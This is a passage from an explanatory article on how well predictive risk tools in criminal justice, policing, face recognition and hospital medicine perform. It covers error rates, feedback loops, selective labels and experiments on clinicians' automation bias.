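Tools for sentencing vary more in accuracy. Fazel and colleagues (2022) reviewed nine and found AUCs from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57–0.75, so small samples probably account for some of the extremes. An older analysis pooled 68 studies from thirteen countries and found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences.

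Very few of these studies report calibration. A judge may therefore know that a high-risk group reoffends more than a low-risk group without knowing whether "high" means a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending. At 20%, four in five people with that label would not reoffend. Whether the risk justifies detention is a legal question that can't be answered without the figure.

The AUCs may be wrong, because researchers seldom observe the outcome directly. They usually count new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on where police patrol. They also can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released. If judges jail people partly for reasons that the tool doesn't record, such as threats made in court, the released defendants are an unrepresentative sample for testing it. Failure to appear in court is a more reliable outcome, since the court records it.

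More complex software might not improve predictions much. Simulations have given mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than a simple weighted checklist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that machine learning has little information to use, because the inputs are usually a few facts such as age and criminal record, unlike the thousands of values in an image.

A tool with an AUC of 0.7 could still predict better than an unaided judge. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on pretrial cases and used the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges to handle the missing outcomes. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But the algorithm was a research model,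 and its success doesn't carry over to the checklists that courts use. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that one of these, the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment, misclassified defendants more often than judges deciding alone.

### Why error rates differ between groups

A tool can have the same PPV and sensitivity in two groups but a much higher false positive rate in one of them. Suppose it assesses 1,000 people in each group, with a PPV and a sensitivity of 0.6 in both. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%.

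In the second group only 200 people will reoffend, and the tool flags 120 of them. To keep the PPV at 0.6, it must also flag 80 of the 800 people who will not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 10%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though flags are correct equally often in both.

The general relationship, where p is the base rate (the share of the group who have the outcome), is:

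False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates match or the tool never raises a false alarm. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but the conflict remains unless it eliminates false alarms entirely. Researchers derived results like this in response to a dispute over whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use, was unfair to black defendants.

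A judge has reason to want equal PPV across groups, so that a flag indicates the same chance of reoffending whoever receives it, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly flagged. Choosing between these measures is a moral and legal decision that most validation studies make without discussion. Desmarais and colleagues looked at 11 studies and found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found lower validity for defendants of colour. These studies mostly compared how often predictions came true, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that comparing false positive rates might have led to a different conclusion.

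Uneven policing can also inflate one group's recorded base rate of reoffending, so some of the apparent conflict may come from the records. A test that uses those same records can't detect this.

The sepsis data from Boston contain a large gap of this kind between age groups. At a single threshold, the false positive rate was 0.8% for patients under 34 and 32.2% for those over 69, so an older patient without sepsis was about 40 times as likely to set off an alert. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, which accounts for much of the gap, but the model was also worse at distinguishing older patients with sepsis from those without it, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.87 for the younger group. The older group's higher false alarm rate came with a benefit, since the model caught 67% of their sepsis cases and only 35% of the younger group's.

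### Avon and Somerset Police

Police forces seldom publish enough data for outsiders to check a risk score. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, an investigation by Wilding and Burgess for the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED, used freedom of information requests to obtain such data from Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England. The force built at least 23 predictive models, and the requests produced more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of them, covering 2017 to 2024. Wilding and Burgess gave the data to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms.

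Eticas found that most of the 13 models had low precision (also called PPV). A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years, so over nine in ten of the people it flagged as high risk would not have gone on to offend. Several models' scores also shifted sharply over time, which Eticas called untypical of well-run systems.

The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model. It said that its audits ran automatically, on a file that nobody deleted after the decision not to use the model. If so, the burglary figures don't show that anyone came under suspicion because of a bad prediction, and three years of low scores may be one poor result repeated many times. The reply doesn't cover the rest of the 13. The force also said that it updates or turns off models that perform badly, and that it was looking for an independent party to review them. (Liberty,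 the campaign group that owns Liberty Investigates, supports a man who is preparing a legal challenge to the programme.)

Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models*, a reply to a request made in June 2025, gives newer scores for nine models. The one that predicts reoffending has an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 75.5% and a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 33.9%. These scores imply that only about 1% of the people in the test reoffended, or about 98 in every 10,000. The model would flag 33 of those 98, miss the other 65 and wrongly flag 11 people who did not reoffend. A model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 99.0%, so the 99.2% is almost no evidence that this model predicts well.

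Some of the other scores are hard to believe. The force gives its model of repeat violence by adults a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%, which would be nearly perfect prediction in a field where researchers usually find AUCs around 0.7. One possible explanation is that the test data included information recorded after the violence. The reoffending scores also conflict with one another. The force lists a fourth measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, for the reoffending model. This coefficient can't exceed the square root of precision times recall, which is 0.51 for this model, but the published value is 0.71. The scores may come from different tests, so the breakdown of 10,000 people is only a rough guide.

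Calibration is even harder to assess. According to Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* page, none of the force's models calculates the probability of an event, and officers use the risk scores to support their own judgement. But officers still have to decide what a high score means. They could rely less on guesswork if the force published how many people in each band of scores went on to offend.

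A model can also become less accurate without any change in the people it scores. Two of the force's models estimated which children were at risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. They originally used both police and Bristol City Council records, and the official who ran the project recalled that they mostly identified children social workers already knew about. The police then stopped using the council's data so that they could use the same approach across their whole area. Council staff found that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars, and that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the lists. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. Reviewers who tried to test the models could not find the source code.

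The force's check for bias compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. This is a weak test because two groups can have the same average score but very different error rates, for example if one group's records are so incomplete that its scores bear little relation to who offends. Eticas called the lack of more detailed testing by ethnicity, gender and social background a significant omission.

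### Face recognition in Western Australia

Readers can misinterpret even a correct error rate if they mistake what it is a percentage of. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports a five-month trial in 2026, in which cameras compared passers-by with a list of people police were looking for or monitoring. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, of which nine were incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of scans. The error rate is 3.1% when divided by the number of alerts instead, nearly 5,000 times as high.

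Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* relays interim figures that show the same contrast. The eight incorrect alerts were 0.0009% of the 905,117 scans but 3.8% of the 209 alerts.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance that a single scan will wrongly flag a passer-by, about one in 153,000. The second gives the chance that an alert an officer receives is wrong, about one in 32. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, argues that police should publish both figures, along with any errors discovered later.

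By either measure the system did well. Its PPV of 97% is far higher than that of any sepsis model in the table above, and the force attributes the low number of errors to a cautious threshold. A cautious threshold also misses more matches, and the published totals don't show how many listed people walked past without an alert. The share of wrong alerts would rise in a crowd with fewer listed people. At the Perth Royal Show the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of error per face scanned, one or two of those alerts, or about 10%, would have been wrong.

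A correct match doesn't mean an arrest was needed. Police made 122 arrests during the trial and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders they had identified. According to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the police commissioner said officers had spoken to everyone wrongly flagged and arrested none of them. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objected to the way police calculated the error rate and proposed also counting how many of the arrests lead to convictions. That count would be useful for measuring the trial's benefits, but it wouldn't measure the accuracy of the matches, because a court can acquit someone the camera identified correctly.

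### How many hospitals test their own models

Thresholds in the Epic study ranged from 14 to 37, which is a strong reason for every hospital to test a model on its own patients. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. According to the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

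Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* gives newer, higher figures, with 82% of hospitals testing models for accuracy, 74% testing for bias and 79% monitoring models after they go into use. How much of the increase is real improvement depends partly on how the results are worded. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked what proportion of a hospital's models staff had tested on local data, and researchers then decide what proportion is enough. The 82% includes hospitals that had tested only some of their models, so the share that had tested all or most of them is lower. The percentages don't measure how good the tests were or whether hospitals changed anything after a poor result.

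Tests for bias may lag partly because they need more data. Suppose a small hospital sees 5,000 patients a year, of whom 150 develop sepsis, and its software catches 60% of them. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%. If a tenth of the sepsis patients belong to one ethnic minority, the estimate for that group is based on only 15 people, and the plausible range widens to about 35% to 85%. The hospital would have to collect records for many years, or pool them with other hospitals, to find out whether the software misses more sepsis in that group than in other patients.

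## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even a hospital with plenty of records can misjudge its software if staff act on the predictions. Their actions change the patient outcomes that the hospital then uses to check whether the software was right.

Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive care patients will die, but 30 of them would survive with continued treatment. If doctors ignore the model and continue treatment, 70 patients die and the model is right 70% of the time. If they trust it and withdraw treatment, all 100 die, including the 30 who would have survived, and the model's measured accuracy rises to 100%.

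This mechanism depends on trust. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction fulfils itself only if people find it credible enough to use, and if using it helps bring about the predicted outcome. The article calls such a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. In the example, the predictions were transformative in 30 deaths and operative in 70, but doctors can't tell which were which because every patient died after treatment stopped. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in coma patients, for whom a wrong prognosis can prevent doctors from ever discovering the error.

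These errors may be common. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,391 people who were comatose after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed those deaths and believed that 913 of the patients (64%) had some chance of recovery. That chance may have been small, so the number who would have lived could be far lower than 913. The experts' opinions are also predictions, and nobody can now check them.

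Patients who stay on treatment despite a poor prognosis provide a partial check on whether such prognoses are correct. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recovery among such patients, which suggests that the doctors' prognoses were seldom wrong. But a small group can't rule out occasional recoveries. If none of 30 patients recovers, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. Those doctors also usually waited at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. Other doctors decide with less certainty. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

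A rule can also remain in force after medicine has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital requires a 10% chance of survival for ECMO and a model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that, none of them will get it. If ECMO then improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's own records won't show the improvement, because none of these patients will have received ECMO there.

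### Good discrimination after a harmful change

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simple setting, that a harmful model's measured accuracy can stay the same or even improve once the model is in use. In this setting, a hospital has previously treated everyone with a condition, or no one. It adopts a model that divides patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature and predicts each group's probability of an outcome. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The researchers call the model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it, and harmful if outcomes get worse for either group.

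Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

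| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

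To cause harm, the new rule must either take a treatment away from a group that was benefiting from it or give one to a group that it hurts. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so even an excellent validation study can't show that the new rule is safe.

A change in AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows whom it treated before. Only one group's treatment has changed, so a wider or narrower gap reveals whether that group is doing better or worse:

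| New rule | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Few real hospitals fit this table, since doctors usually treated some patients and not others before they had a model. The proof also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. In numerical experiments without patient data, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. They criticise American and European regulators' guidance for centring monitoring on predictive performance.

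Calibration is more revealing. The researchers prove that a model that was calibrated on past patients stays calibrated in use only if nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect. Unchanged calibration therefore suggests that the model made no difference to outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them would now survive. A hospital that checked calibration in each group would notice the difference, though it would still need to rule out other causes, such as sicker patients.

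### Police patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software can create a similar loop. Officers record the crimes they find where the software sends them, and those records lead the software to send officers back to the same areas.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this with drug crime in Oakland, California. Two clusters of mainly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large American vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second simulation, patrols found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm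 sent them. Once these extra crimes were added to its data, the algorithm predicted an ever wider gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest.

No police force acted on these predictions. PredPol told Mic that it avoided predicting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. She also pointed out that the second simulation would hold even if the survey estimates were wrong. That simulation does depend on patrols finding extra crime, which is more plausible for drug possession than for burglary.

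Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls, each representing a recorded crime in area A or area B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to that area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If the urn holds n_A and n_B balls, and the true crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next ball added belongs to area A is:

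n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

To learn the true rates, the police would need this chance to be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The extra terms, n_A and n_B, mean that past records influence which crimes the police find next. If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the 11% rate eventually gets every patrol.

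The feedback loop can take a very long time to concentrate patrols in one area. If each area starts with ten balls and the police keep every record, the average drift would take more than 300 billion recorded crimes to give the second area 90% of patrols. This can happen much faster when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, the busier area was getting every patrol, though it had only 57% of the estimated drug use.

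Their correction is to discard a share of each area's discovered crimes equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. He finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then ignore 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates without changing the prediction software. The correction works only if an officer is equally likely to detect a given crime in either area. If officers search more people in A, it won't remove the resulting bias.

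Counting crimes that residents report also weakens the loop, because those reports don't depend on where the officer went. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight would send about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland area instead of 57%. The error is modest, but the formula assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate in both areas.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in a Los Angeles field trial that two of them had helped conduct. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps of 20 small target areas. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's areas, and officers didn't know which. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's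 days and the analysts' days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but these areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5%, against 14.9%).

This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did. It doesn't show that either set of arrests was fair, and it leaves out stops and searches. The trial was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within each division, so crimes recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps on the other. The software predicted burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so the trial provides little evidence about drug enforcement. Brantingham and colleagues themselves advise pessimism about software that uses arrests or predicts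 crimes that police have discretion over.

### Successful warnings that look wrong

A prediction can also appear wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent 30 cases. Only 10 of the flagged patients develop sepsis, so the model's PPV appears to be 10%, when it would have been 40% without treatment. A nurse who sees 90 apparent false alarms has reason to ignore the next one, and the hospital may abandon software that helped prevent 30 cases. If the developer retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the new version may rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

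Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could help explain the Epic Sepsis Model's poor results in 2021. It probably explains little of them, because most of the newer version's alerts were also false at the Boston hospitals, where staff never saw its scores and so couldn't have prevented sepsis by acting on them.

Police predictions can fail in the same way. If a patrol car deters a burglar, no crime occurs in the target area and the prediction looks wrong. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrol when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% when they used the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

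### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether a prediction was right. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a court can learn whether a defendant would miss his hearing only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Medicine has an older name for it, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983 on patients who never receive the definitive test for a disease.

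Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and 50 of them make threats in court. If released, 60% of those 50 would reoffend, compared with 20% of the other 50. The judge hears the threats and jails the defendants who made them, so the records include reoffending outcomes only for the others. A developer using those records would conclude that the score means a 20% risk. If the court then released everyone with the score, 40% would reoffend.

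More data of the same kind won't solve the problem. Standard statistical corrections give extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones, but they assume that the records contain every relevant difference and that every defendant had some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because some people look so dangerous that no judge would release them.

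Without such assumptions, researchers can often give only a range. If a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them reoffend, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the jailed defendants would have reoffended, to 44%, if all of them would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when judges know things that are not in the data.

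### Study designs that avoid these problems

Before a hospital starts using a model, it can run the model silently, as the Boston hospitals did. Nobody acts on the scores, so they can't change the outcomes they predict. But the test measures accuracy only under the hospital's existing care. It also can't show what would have happened to coma patients if doctors had continued the treatment they withdrew on their own judgement.

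Once a model is in use, a hospital can randomly choose a hold-out group of patients who receive standard care regardless of their score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a source of unbiased data for retraining, but notes that such groups are difficult to set up. One difficulty is ethical, since doctors may be unwilling to ignore a warning they believe. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes the easier remedy of giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This works poorly if doctors act on nearly every prediction, because few uninfluenced cases remain and the patients in them may be unusual.

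Selective labels require a different solution, which is to observe some outcomes regardless of predicted risk. A hospital can give the definitive test to a random sample of patients, including those who seem healthy. A police force can send some patrols to random places. Courts can't as easily release defendants at random, but researchers can learn from the people whom only lenient judges release, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with cases randomly assigned to judges. This method can't show how defendants whom every judge jails would have behaved if released.

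For coma patients, researchers can delay the prognosis. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a planned trial in which doctors must wait for a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial, before withdrawing life support because they expect a poor recovery. A physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the assessment and gives no advice on withdrawal. These rules prevent early self-fulfilling decisions and keep the comparison between treatments fair, but a wrong prognosis after 72 hours could still go unnoticed.

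Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without it. Such a trial can detect harm or benefit to patients whether the AUC rises or falls. It tests the model together with caregivers' response to it, so a disappointing result could mean that the predictions were poor or that caregivers didn't follow them.

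## Experiments with clinicians

A laboratory experiment can distinguish poor predictions from clinicians' poor responses to them, because the researchers choose which advice will be wrong. They show clinicians archived scans or short written cases, called vignettes, for which the researchers already know the correct answers. Each case comes with advice that appears to come from software.

The measured harm from wrong advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone. The gap between right and wrong advice is 30 points, because it also includes the 5-point benefit of right advice. One influential mammography experiment measured only the gap between right and wrong advice.

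### Wrong advice on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

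*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans from 20 cases, once without AI and once with it. The table shows how both groups did, including when the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
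|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Same brain scans, AI false alarm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The three groups of radiologists rated mammograms almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested them only with accurate software would not have learned how differently they would respond to its errors. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

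However, Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, points out that the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI. They might have misjudged some of the 12 with wrong advice anyway. If those images were unusually hard, the fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice. The aneurysm experiment avoids this problem by comparing readers with themselves. Its false alarms strongly affected inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

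Software can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images less. This supports the view that people defer partly because automation draws their attention away, and suggests that some of the radiologists never considered the evidence that the AI was wrong.

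Trainees may be especially vulnerable to wrong advice from software, but the evidence is limited. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), tested software that highlights signs of autism in children's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time (none of four decisions) and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time (four of six). These counts are inferred from the published percentages.

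These experiments suggest that experience offers some protection, contrary to the claim by Janhonen and colleagues that experts are as prone to complacency as amateurs. The two views may concern different situations. A specialist who looks closely at a scan can recognise a false alarm, but her expertise doesn't help if the software has led her to look less closely.

### When bad advice outweighs good

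In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of good AI advice and the harm from bad AI advice among 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They saw two cases without AI predictions, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

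Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If q is the share of cases with biased predictions, the benefit and harm are equal when:

(1 − q) × 2.9 = q × 11.3

This gives q = 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. If more than one prediction in five were biased, the clinicians would be more accurate without the software.

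This break-even point isn't the model's total error rate, because the 2.9-point gain already reflects the sound model's ordinary mistakes. It is also very uncertain, ranging from 3% with the least favourable ends of the two confidence intervals to 42% with the most favourable ends.

The calculation assumes that clinicians would respond to each prediction the same way no matter how common bad predictions were. It also assumes that a diagnosis lost to bad advice is no worse than one missed for lack of good advice. If errors caused by bad advice did twice as much harm, the break-even point would fall to about 11%.

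An overall gain can also hide a serious loss for one group. Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients are over 80 and the model is biased only for them. Accuracy would fall by 11.3 points for those patients and rise by 2.9 points for the rest, so average accuracy would rise by 0.8 points (0.85 × 2.9 − 0.15 × 11.3). Based on that average, the hospital would probably judge the software a modest success.

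### Doctors who see the software fail

Clinicians in these experiments didn't find out whether their answers were right. On a ward they often would, and they might then learn to ignore a bad tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this by giving physicians immediate feedback that contradicted an AI's labels.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

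The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated how effective it was in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their average rating was 69.5 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians made the labels look true by following them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because fewer of the others got an effective drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would have thought the AI was right, as with the self-fulfilling prognoses in intensive care.

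To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare recovery rates among only the patients she had treated. There would typically be about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, so the two rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance. Any one physician could reasonably have remained unsure. But chance differences would have favoured each group about equally often, whereas the physicians' average ratings clearly favoured the patients the AI had labelled sensitive.

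The second experiment used a drug that had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. Another 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients the AI had labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. The AI's labels can explain the 20-point difference, but probably not most of the 47 points for patients it had marked as poor candidates, since people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway.

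Neither experiment shows that physicians defer to AI in particular. The researchers had no comparison group that saw labels from a human or that saw no labels, and their earlier experiments on the general public found the same pattern without describing the classification as AI-based. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels, which is further evidence that questionnaires about trust predict reliance poorly.

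Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible in this setting. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and had no reason to think the AI was untested. A doctor treating real pneumonia would have far more evidence for questioning a label.

### Errors in a language model's advice

Doctors increasingly consult large language models, which write a fluent answer to almost any question instead of returning a score. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of errors in such answers. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate a language model's output. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about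 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. The others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, including their alternative diagnoses and proposed next steps, without knowing who was in which group. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

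Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the harm in those cases was probably greater than the average across all six. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference in the altered cases would be about 28 points. Even this may understate the effect on physicians who read the bad advice, since some never consulted it. However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have done alone.

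### Automation bias and anchoring

A doctor can move towards the software's answer without adopting it. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number or suggestion pulls someone's judgement too far. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring separately from automation bias in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In both sessions, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

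The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. The rate was about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. These rates are a narrower measure than the 60-point gap in the mammography experiment because they leave out cases that the doctor would have got wrong anyway.

Anchoring requires a measure of how far people move. A common one is the weight of advice:

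Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight of the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

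They interpret this as moderate anchoring, but giving the AI's estimate equal weight isn't necessarily a mistake, and the experts did become more accurate with AI. Averaging two estimates is the best policy when they are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If one is more accurate, it should get more weight.

Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. They didn't abandon correct answers more often under pressure, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. Experts with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

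### Good advice that doctors don't use

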